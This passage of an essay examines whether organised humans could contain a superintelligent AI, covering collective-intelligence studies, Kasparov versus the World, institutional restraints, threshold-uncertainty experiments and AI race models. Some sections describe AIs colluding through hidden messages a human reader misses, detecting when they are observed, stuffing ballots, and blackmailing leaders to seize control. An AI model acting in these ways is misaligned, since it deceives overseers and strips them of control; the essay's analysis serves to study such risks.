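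The large pooled study doesn't settle the matter. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it included only studies by Riedl's own team and left out others, most of which had conflicting results. An earlier review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. This pattern is worrying, though it may be because the independent teams used different tests. Some of the factor's supporters have since adopted a more complicated model. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed data from 22 studies, with the same numbers of people and groups as the pooled study, and favoured a hierarchy of three factors, named in the title as memory, attention and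 reasoning.

Premise 2 depends more on which tasks a general factor covers than on whether one exists. Rowe, Hattie and Munro describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but not for tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflict. Containing an AI would involve all three, so a group that had passed a test of collective intelligence might still be bad at it. The groups in these studies also had at most six members, and none faced an opponent trying to outwit them.

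A smaller result, closer to the problem, comes from a 2015 study described by AI Impacts, in which groups whose members had worked together before detected deception better than newly formed groups. An institution may one day have to decide whether an AI is only pretending to be well behaved, and this is some evidence that its staff should already have worked together by then.

### Kasparov against the World

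In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game on the internet against the public. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov played White, and Black played whichever move got the most votes. Four expert commentators published their recommendations on Microsoft's gaming site, and players argued about moves on a bulletin board, some with the help of chess programs.

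The game soon became more than a vote. At move 10 Irina Krush, one of the four commentators, suggested a completely new move, which Kasparov called "a great move, an important contribution to chess". In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen recounts that this raised her standing and helped her take on a coordinating role. From then until move 50, the World always played the move she recommended, even when the other three commentators disagreed. Some people said the game was really Kasparov versus Krush, a description she rejected. Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

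The World's game started to go wrong at move 51, when it narrowly chose a pawn move that had received less scrutiny and had almost no support from the commentators. Somebody calling himself Jose Unodos claimed to have found a way to vote many times. By move 58 the World could hope for a draw at best. Salon (1999) reported that Krush's analysis didn't appear online in time for thousands of players to read it, and the World made a questionable move. Krush resigned as a commentator. On the next move the World voted to give away its queen, and Microsoft cancelled the vote because it suspected ballot stuffing. In Slashdot's *Chess Dispute*, Richard Bean blamed an e-mail delayed on Microsoft's servers, and argued that many members had voted for the queen sacrifice only once, as a legitimate protest. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

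The World might not have drawn even if the e-mail had arrived on time. According to *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, a computer analysis that Peter Karrer completed in November found two wins for White that all the human analysts had missed. These wins apparently existed even if the World had played Krush's move, though Kasparov would still have had to find one of them. Thousands of well-coordinated people had played at roughly the level of the best player alive, then lost the ability to coordinate because one message arrived late and nobody could trust the ballot.

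Kasparov beat the World by playing chess, but an AI might have found it easier to delay the e-mail or stuff the ballot box. It would also be unlikely to wait about two days for each pair of moves, the average in this game. The World's players had fixed rules, a board that everyone could see, and an opponent who moved only on his turn, while people trying to contain an AI may have none of these.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

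Some writers think that humanity already has a much stronger team than Krush's. *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, argues that civilisation is "already a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests". In its view, civilisation is superintelligent because it combines what people and institutions know to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. It is aligned because it increasingly relies on voluntary cooperation, and people make a voluntary deal only if each of them expects to gain. The chapter therefore recommends bringing many AIs into this system as new participants, each kept small enough for the others to hold in check, rather than building one supreme AI.

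Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made a similar claim in a November 2025 talk. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He gave the example of Japanese factories after the Second World War, where managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process. No worker on the line understood everything that goes into a car, but those who knew how their own step fitted in could find ways to improve it.

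Civilisation can do things that no individual could, such as make a pencil, which takes more separate skills than one person is likely to learn. But it often does worse than a fairly sensible person would, which a superintelligence would hardly ever do. A reader of AI Impacts' survey makes this argument about corporations in a comment. If a chess program makes a move that looks foolish, you should assume that you have missed something, whereas a corporation's foolish-looking decision may simply be foolish. For example, a corporation's share price may jump on the day it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known for years that he was a mistake. The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences. A reply accepts that corporations are far from the most dangerous thing that could exist, but says that people may still learn from past attempts to restrain powerful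 agents in advance.

The claim that civilisation is aligned with human interests is harder to accept. Slave traders and plantation owners made voluntary deals with one another, and the people they sold had no say. The Foresight Institute chapter itself mentions people's atrocities against animals, which it attributes to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. A pig farm may benefit everyone who agreed to it. If AIs came to treat people as people treat pigs, civilisation could keep getting richer through voluntary deals among the AIs.

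The chapter's answer is comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better than you at everything can gain by trading with you. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off spending her time on surgery. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or give the stronger party a reason to trade for what it could take. The chapter accepts this last point, saying that an AI's desire for resources is harmless only as long as the AI has to satisfy it by voluntary cooperation. Somebody therefore has to prevent theft, or at least deter it.

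### What charters, law and competition can restrain

A corporation is a useful test because it can act without a conscience even when most of its employees have one. It can own property, sue people and outlive its founders. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, warn against treating markets and states as agents, since they are ways of organising information and decisions. The warning is fair, but people have spent centuries trying to stop such arrangements from doing harm, and some of what they learned applies whether or not a company has a mind.

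A charter sets out an organisation's purpose, but someone else has to enforce it. England's queen chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the early nineteenth century it had its own army and ruled much of India. The British government was able to take over its rule there in 1858 because the government was still the stronger party. A charter for a superintelligence would be of little use if nobody was stronger than the superintelligence.

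Law adds penalties, which work only if someone detects the offence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution properly only while the test was running. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, even though the cars had passed every official test. This is encouraging for anyone dealing with an unreliable AI, but the cars' software was not designed to detect measurements on the road, and an AI might also detect when it is being observed outside official tests.

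Competition restrains a firm from overcharging its customers, because they can go elsewhere, but it does little to protect people who are not customers. Farrell and colleagues give the example of carbon emissions, whose harm may not be reflected in market prices unless a government taxes them. Public bodies also overlook problems. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks had many capable economists, but they had reduced the economy to a few key variables and missed the trouble building up in housing, to which they paid little attention.

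Other institutions have made such systems safer. Farrell and colleagues list libel law and peer review for print, and election law, deposit insurance and securities regulation for democracies, markets and bureaucracies. These worked to varying degrees, needed continual revision, and required sustained effort to create. According to the Foresight Institute, the designers of the US Constitution gave each official only the power the job required and set institutions against each other. They accepted slower government because avoiding tyranny mattered more to them than building the best possible state. A similar design for AI would give each system only the access it needs and have a different system, or a person, check its work.

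Most restraints on a corporation, however, work because it is made of people. An accountant can refuse to sign, an engineer can call a journalist, a director can go to prison, and all of them have to sleep. An AI lacking human morality has no employees with consciences. AI Impacts adds that a fence can keep people in one place but is less reliable against software that can spread by copying itself. It also leaves open whether people can control an organisation without making it less intelligent. If they can't, every company will be tempted to loosen the controls on its AI to get better work out of it.

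### Speed, copies and secret agreements

The most obvious objection to premise 2 is that machines could form better groups than people. Every new doctor takes years to train, but once a company has trained one capable AI, it can run many copies at once, each with everything the original learned. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by the Foresight Institute, describes an AI that takes over most of the world's computers and then has millions or billions of cooperating copies. Fifty copies of an AI could also exchange long documents in moments, whereas fifty people who need to keep each other informed will spend most of their day in meetings.

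AIs might also be better than people at trusting one another. People can't read each other's minds, so they can never be certain that a partner will keep a promise. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied agents that can read each other's source code. Such agents might cooperate where we would normally expect them to cheat, because each can prove beforehand what the other will do. The chapter warns that AIs could use such binding commitments to cooperate better than humans. This threatens the chapter's own safety plan, which relies on AIs keeping each other in check. If they can make firm agreements with each other but not with us, they may prefer to act together. The danger is partly theoretical at present, because nobody can prove much about what a large AI model will do by examining the billions of numbers that make it up.

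Simpler kinds of collusion are already possible. In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues that the chapter describes, an AI had unfavourable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but it was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers found this cryptic, but a second AI understood the warning and changed its investment advice. The experiment shows that a person could read every message between two AIs and still miss what they were telling each other. The researchers set up the situation, so it doesn't show that AIs would collude this way unprompted.

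A million copies of one model, however, will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers won't remove those mistakes. A copy also won't be very good at spotting an error that it would have made itself, whereas in the 1932 experiment other members of the group caught most of the wrong suggestions. Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, reports that groups did best with moderate differences in how their members think, because too much difference made it hard to agree on a plan. Humans already differ plenty, but developers could reduce the copies' weakness by training models that differ from each other, and Farrell and colleagues suggest having such models debate.

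### Where organised people still have an advantage

In chess, organised groups of people no longer have any advantage over machines. The World team played well against Kasparov, but a crowd of amateurs would add nothing to the moves of a modern chess program. The same will probably happen in any field with a clear goal, a quick way to check the result and plenty of opportunity to practise. If containing an AI meant beating it at finding flaws in computer code, relying on a group of people would be unwise.

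People have an advantage over AI on long projects with unclear goals. Governments and companies run projects that last for decades, whereas OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours, and METR found models poor at designing new tests of AI. This evidence concerns today's models, which are improving quickly, and mostly compares them with individuals rather than groups. Graf-Drasch and colleagues found that human groups also struggle with badly defined tasks, so the advantage may come less from collective intelligence than from current models being unreliable.

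People's more durable advantage is that they control things an AI needs. They own the data centres, run the power stations, make the chips and write the laws. They can decline to build a system, or switch it off, without being cleverer than it or understanding how it thinks. No experiment has tested whether this would be enough against a superintelligence, which might persuade people to give up that control. In Ord's scenario, an AI blackmails world leaders or promises them power.

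Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible if people act while they still control the AI systems. They could lose that control even if no AI escapes, by letting AI systems run the data centres, check other AI systems and advise on whether to switch them off, because this is cheaper than paying people to do it. If people handed over all these jobs, they would have to outthink the machine to get them back, which is how they are least likely to beat it.

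## Why people who agree on a danger may still fail to act together

The people who run the data centres and write the laws can contain an AI only if enough of them act at once. If one company keeps a dangerous model switched off while its competitor runs a similar one, the world is hardly any safer. Premise 3 is that humans can overcome the conflicts of interest that keep them from acting together. They may fail even if they all see the danger and none of them wants the disaster.

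### The collective action problem

In a collective action problem, each party gains by leaving the effort to others, so all end up worse off. Suppose twelve families share a building with a leaking roof. Each family wants the roof repaired but would like the other eleven to pay for it, so it doesn't get repaired. The two-party version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

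*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI safety has the same problem. When a company prepares for an AI emergency, everyone is a little safer, but that company alone pays for the standby staff and the delayed product. Companies therefore prepare less than they would all like the industry to. They also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a company that publishes the exact conditions under which it will stop has less freedom when a competitor gets ahead.

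Some shared dangers are easier to deal with. If two people know their leaking boat will sink unless both of them bail, neither is tempted to leave the bailing to the other.

### Ten countries and a threshold

Suppose ten countries can each contribute 1 unit towards preventing a catastrophe in which each would lose 5, and everyone knows that prevention takes exactly 10 units. If nine countries contribute, the tenth will too, because refusing would save it 1 unit but lose it 5. If no country contributes, none will start, because a country that contributed alone would lose its 1 unit and suffer the catastrophe anyway. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no country can do better by changing only its own choice. The countries only have to settle on the better equilibrium, and talking to each other might be enough to do that.

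Now suppose that the amount needed is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. This is threshold uncertainty, which means not knowing how much effort is needed to avoid a catastrophe, or where the point of no return lies. Each unit paid now cuts the risk by 1/20. A country that pays 1 gets back only 0.25, a twentieth of the 5 it stands to lose, although its payment is worth 2.5 to the ten countries together. Each country does best by not paying, whatever the others do, so nobody pays and the catastrophe is certain. If all ten had paid, each would have spent 1 to gain 2.5, and the risk would have fallen to a half.

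The catastrophe is just as bad in both cases, and the average amount needed rises only from 10 to 10.5, so uncertainty alone explains the change from the leaking boat to the leaking roof.

A little uncertainty does less harm. If the countries know that the answer is 7, 8, 9 or 10, each equally likely, the tenth unit cuts the risk by a quarter. That is worth 1.25 to the country that pays it, so it will pay as long as the other nine do. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, give a formula for the widest range of uncertainty at which cooperation can still hold:

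φ = *X* / (*c* − *b*)

Here *X* is the loss each party suffers if the catastrophe happens, *c* is what a party gives up to supply one unit of effort, and *b* is the benefit each party gets from a unit whether or not the group avoids the catastrophe. For the ten countries, φ is 5 / (1 − 0), or 5. The range from 7 to 10 is well within this limit, and the range from 1 to 20 is far outside it.

### What happened when people played for money

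In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it, with a chance of 90 per cent in some groups, 50 per cent in others and 10 per cent in the rest. Five groups out of ten reached the target at 90 per cent, one in ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

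It was reasonable for the groups facing a 10 per cent risk to miss the target. A fair share of it was €20 each, while a student who kept all €40 could expect to lose only €4. At 90 per cent, that expected loss rose to €36. Half the groups still missed the target, even though it was public. These students could see what the others had paid but had no way to discuss it.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which the players could communicate. The 400 students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to buy a number of chips.

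When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight groups out of ten reached it. Another ten groups knew the threshold but were told that the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. The remaining 20 groups knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, but a spinning wheel chose the exact number only after they had bought their chips. All 20 suffered the catastrophe, whether or not they knew the size of the loss.

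The example of the ten countries helps explain these failures. If all ten students bought all their cheap chips, the group had 100 chips. Each further chip cost €1 and cut the risk by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also earned the buyer 5 cents, so the buyer got back 20 cents for each euro, while the group as a whole got €2. With a known threshold, groups bought about 151 chips on average. When only the threshold was uncertain, they bought about 77, even though they had proposed higher targets.

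In the 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg had 500 students play, again in groups of ten, and varied the range in which the threshold could fall while keeping its average at 150. The formula puts the limit at a range of 15.8 chips, so cooperation should be possible when players know the threshold is between 145 and 155 but should fail when they know only that it is between 140 and 160.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
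|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 range still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The results for a threshold of exactly 150 and for the 100–200 range match those from 2012 so closely that they may come from the same groups, and if so, they aren't a second confirmation. The three ranges in between are new, and the jump comes where the formula predicts.

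The last column shows that promises can be unreliable. In 2012, of the 200 players who knew the threshold, two bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, and each caused a group to fail. When nobody knew the threshold, most people broke their pledges, and they said afterwards that they had used proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. Companies' promises about AI safety would therefore be weak evidence of what they will do, unless keeping those promises is in each company's interest.

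Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning halfway through a game would help groups avoid catastrophe. Forty groups of six played ten rounds, with $40 for each player. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided catastrophe 90 per cent of the time, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had an average chance of 42 per cent of avoiding it. Other groups started with this wide range, then learned after five rounds that the threshold was between $84 and $156, or between $108 and $132. The vaguer warning didn't help, as groups that received it had a 38 per cent chance. The narrower one raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with ten groups of each kind this improvement could have been luck.

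Even the groups that received the narrow warning mostly aimed for $120, which gave them about an even chance of being safe. Another $2 from each player would have removed the danger.

In the newer experiment the threshold could be as low as zero, so a group that paid about $101, the average, automatically had a 42 per cent chance of reaching it. Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold was never below 100, and groups typically bought fewer chips than that. The difference between 42 per cent and the zero they found therefore doesn't show that playing several rounds makes uncertainty less harmful.

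### From students to governments and companies

A government that misjudges a dangerous AI might lose a country, while a student risks only €15. The larger stake could make leaders more careful, but they are also risking other people's lives and may think mostly about the next election. Students also decide for themselves, whereas a minister may have to persuade a cabinet and a parliament before either cooperating or cheating.

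In some ways the students had an easier task than the companies and governments dealing with AI. They knew the exact range in which the threshold lay, whereas nobody can give such a range for AI, and some experts doubt that there is a threshold at all. The students also started with equal amounts of money. Most importantly, a student who contributed less than the others saved only a few euros, whereas a company or government that does less to prevent the danger could win a market or an advantage in war.

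In other ways governments are better placed to cooperate than the students in the poker-chip games. They can inspect each other, impose tariffs, sign binding treaties and remember who cheated ten years ago. The students met once, under false names or letters, and could not punish anyone.

These experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation among people who would otherwise manage it, but weak evidence of how often governments or companies would fail. In 2009, for instance, climate negotiators agreed to keep warming below 2 °C and pledged cuts too small to achieve it, as the students did with their chips. But countries also disagreed about money and historical blame, which the students did not have to settle.

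Mengesha reasonably extends the experiments to AI, arguing that companies will invest too little in safety as long as they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds lie. Mengesha also claims that cooperation collapses when the consequences of crossing a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found the opposite. This matters for AI because people may never agree on whether a catastrophe would kill thousands or billions. If the experiments are a guide, they could still cooperate, provided they agreed on what would cause it.

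### A race in which safety costs speed

AI companies are also trying to beat each other, which makes their problem harder than the students'. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

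The teams may also dislike losing to each other. Their enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't care which team succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, but this arises only if the team wins, which with *n* teams happens 1/*n* of the time. The temptation and the cost balance when

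*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, every team is completely safe. More teams or more enmity reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when talent decides most races.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. The table gives this chance, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ is 2. At that value, the most capable team's advantage over the least capable can be as much as twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions.

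| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because no team then knows that it is behind. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions only as far as it must to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it, so the danger is greatest when the two are close in capability.

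The pattern has exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

The model is most useful for showing how teams that all dread a disaster could make one likely without anybody behaving irrationally. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that only one team wins, that a losing team can't cause a disaster, and that teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other or make a deal.

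People seem to take more risks when their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop an imaginary AI safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so.

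The effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Because a player's recklessness never endangered the opponent, the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about a shared catastrophe.

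Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. A company that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

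Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from someone else's scenario and adjusted the model to fit them, so only the figures for the common rule are results. Still, the comparison suggests that companies might want a rule that none of them would follow alone, because if one company slowed down, its competitors would slow down only partly. Gan also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Each company would therefore gain as much as before by going faster.

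### How groups have made restraint last

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied fishing grounds, pastures, forests and irrigation systems whose users had run them for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share:

- clear limits on what the shared resource is and who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions and ask people to contribute in proportion to what they get
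- a say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- governments that allow the users to organise themselves
- small groups nested inside larger ones, where the resource is large

Elinor Ostrom's work refutes the idea that people who share something will always ruin it unless a government or a private owner takes it over. Frontier developers already meet some of the conditions that help people manage a shared resource, since there are few of them, they know each other and they could write rules that suit their work. Monitoring is harder, because any villager can see whose cow is on the common, but a company can train a model in secret. Penalties that start small also work only if everyone survives the first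 offence. And a dangerous AI would harm billions of people who have no say in a developer's rules.

*Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* reports a laboratory test of Ostrom's idea of nested groups. Nine players had to raise €180 over ten rounds, either as a single group or as three groups of three. The researchers thought the results favoured her approach. But everyone knew the target, so the experiment doesn't show that small groups would help when the threshold is unknown.

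Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the ten countries face the range from 1 to 20 again every year, and agree that if anyone cheats, nobody will pay again. A country that cheats saves 1 and loses 0.25 from the higher risk, so it gains 0.75 that year. In every later year it loses the 1.5 it would have gained from cooperation. Cheating therefore leaves it better off only if the chance of another year is below one in three.

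Countries can learn from repeated failures to act together only if they survive each catastrophe. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed could learn and do better if they played again. If Price's "first time round" means that one failure would be final, humanity would have to learn on smaller problems first.

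The threat to stop cooperating also fails to deter cheating if nobody can detect it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up.

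This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which knowledge usually makes things worse. But teams in that model choose once and can't respond to anyone else's restraint. A team that can't negotiate takes more risks when it knows a rival is close. Teams that have agreed to slow down, however, need to be able to check that the others are doing so. The case for openness therefore depends on having an agreement to check. Without one, telling competitors how capable your AI is might make them hurry.

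Sharing the technology itself could have a different effect from revealing how good it is. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings at once, no company could get ahead and all would slow to the same pace. In practice, companies publish late and withhold the best parts, and anyone can use a published discovery, including people who have not joined any agreement.

Another remedy is to pay reluctant countries to contribute. When one of the ten countries pays its unit, it ends up 0.75 worse off, but the other nine gain 2.25 between them. If each of the nine gave it 0.1, all ten would be better off. But each would rather leave the payment to the other eight. In a deal between two or three parties, each has fewer others to leave it to. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) mentions a joint announcement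 by the United States and China, which many people read as an attempt to encourage less willing countries.

*IAEA Solution* (2022) analyses a leader that shares some of its technology with a laggard, instead of paying it money, in return for restraint on the most dangerous kinds of technology. Such a bargain can sometimes hold when neither side can check the other's compliance and when buying off the laggard would fail. Whether it holds depends on how far ahead the leader is, and under some conditions the lead must be neither too small nor too large.

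Countries can also make it expensive to stay out of a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend restricting trade with countries that don't join, as the agreement that protected the ozone layer did. If a country loses more trade by staying out than it saves by free riding, it will want to join as long as the others do. For AI, members might refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, though this would do little to a country that makes its own.

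### A dilemma or a matter of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that governments face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, also called an assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would rather cooperate, but if one races, the other does better to race as well. As in the leaking boat, there are two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both race, and each side will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. The subtitle of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar claim, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

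A rough sum shows when this would be true. Suppose a government can win a prize worth *W* by racing while its rival holds back, but has a probability *p* of losing control of its AI, at a cost of *L*. Racing looks attractive if

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *L*

*The Manhattan Trap* uses the example of a state that is 90 per cent sure it could control a superintelligence, so *p*, the chance of losing control, is 10 per cent. The state should hold back if it thinks losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Most governments would presumably think so if losing control meant the end of the state and everyone in it. But if the rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger remains even if the state holds back, and it gives up its chance of winning, so it will race too.

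A government that puts *p*, the probability of disaster, at 1 per cent should hold back only if the loss is more than 99 times the prize. Optimists and pessimists can therefore be playing different games against each other. Glenn observes that each company thinks itself more responsible than its rivals. This belief makes the problem worse, because each company will use a low *p* for itself and a high one for everybody else.

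Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about companies. In their model, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster, how fast safety improves and how much the firms currently earn. When these are low, the firms always race. When they are moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when they are high, only restraint is. Current earnings matter because a profitable firm has more to lose. On this reasoning, a rich developer should be easier to restrain than a desperate one, provided its wealth doesn't depend on racing.

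Which of the two readings is right therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger. The mixed response to Amodei's call for a slowdown doesn't reveal much about those beliefs. The companies that supported him may have been willing to hold back if the others did, or may only have wanted the others to hold back. Anyone who opposed him because they thought the danger was small had no reason to hold back even if the others did, so an assurance game would not describe their choice.

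The incentive to cooperate also depends on whether a single reckless party could cause the disaster. If so, every capable developer has to take part, and each knows that leaving would wreck the agreement. That gives each a strong reason to stay, but one developer who thinks the danger is imaginary can make the agreement fail. If the danger instead grows a little with each company's efforts, each can tell itself that its own contribution hardly matters, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

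The two sides must also be able to notice cheating before it gives anyone a decisive lead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games, concludes that the best chances come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and eventually agreeing treaties with rigorous verification. The games reflect their designers' assumptions about AI races, but the order makes sense because two governments that have never checked anything together are unlikely to start with their most secret laboratories. This is a reason to value even modest AI talks between the United States and China.

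Finally, the parties would have to know roughly where the danger begins. In the experiments, people needed to know the threshold to within about 10 per cent, and 30 per cent was too vague. No such figure exists for AI, and METR reports that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Until the measurements improve, fear of catastrophe alone probably won't hold an agreement together. Governments and companies would have to agree on a limit they can observe, such as how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and penalise anyone who crosses it, even if nobody can prove that crossing it would lead to disaster.

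## Whether AI tools can improve collective judgement in time

Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed when they didn't know where the threshold was, and most of their members broke pledges that nobody could enforce. A good forecaster might have narrowed the range of possible thresholds, and a good inspector might have made the pledges more reliable. Some writers want present-day AI to do jobs like these, so that human groups can judge and act better before more dangerous AI arrives.

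AI tools could help people who disagree find a position they all accept, estimate how likely future events are, and help rivals negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Researchers have tested the first two uses far more than the third, although rivals probably need the third most.

### The case for building the tools early

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, expects companies to build most valuable tools soon after the technology allows. Less profitable tools may take longer, but deliberate effort could bring some of them forward by many months or even years. For example, people could collect records of bad decisions to train an AI adviser, design tests that show which negotiation tool works best, or build a brand that officials trust before they need its tools.

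Even a small head start could determine whether governments have a useful tool in place before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away, and a tool that would help governments deal with it becomes possible in 18. If officials take a year to adopt the tool, they will have it six months too late, but if someone has prepared them to adopt it in three months, they will have it three months early.

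Forethought also points out that anyone can build a helpful tool alone, whereas delaying a harmful one often takes agreement among competitors. People can therefore build helpful tools without solving the collective action problem, but they still face it when they want to use them, because a tool that mediates or inspects is useless unless both sides accept it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people still thought at their usual speed. It compares this to living through all the inventions since 1925 while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Good AI advisers might help, but human thought and parliamentary timetables would still limit how quickly decisions could be made. The paper therefore recommends starting to test AI tools for advice and deal-making now, though some other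 preparations can wait.

### A machine that drafts common ground

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it on small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever speaking to one another:

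1. Each person wrote a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the machine combined the predictions as if it were counting votes.
4. The people ranked the leading drafts themselves and privately criticised the winner.
5. The machine used the criticisms to write new drafts, which the people ranked again.

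In one test with 75 groups of six, the researchers picked a random member of each group to write a statement to compete with the machine's, and promised a bonus each time the group preferred it. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead, and the human writers were amateurs who had no chance to revise their work after criticism. In other groups, people preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one about two-thirds of the time.

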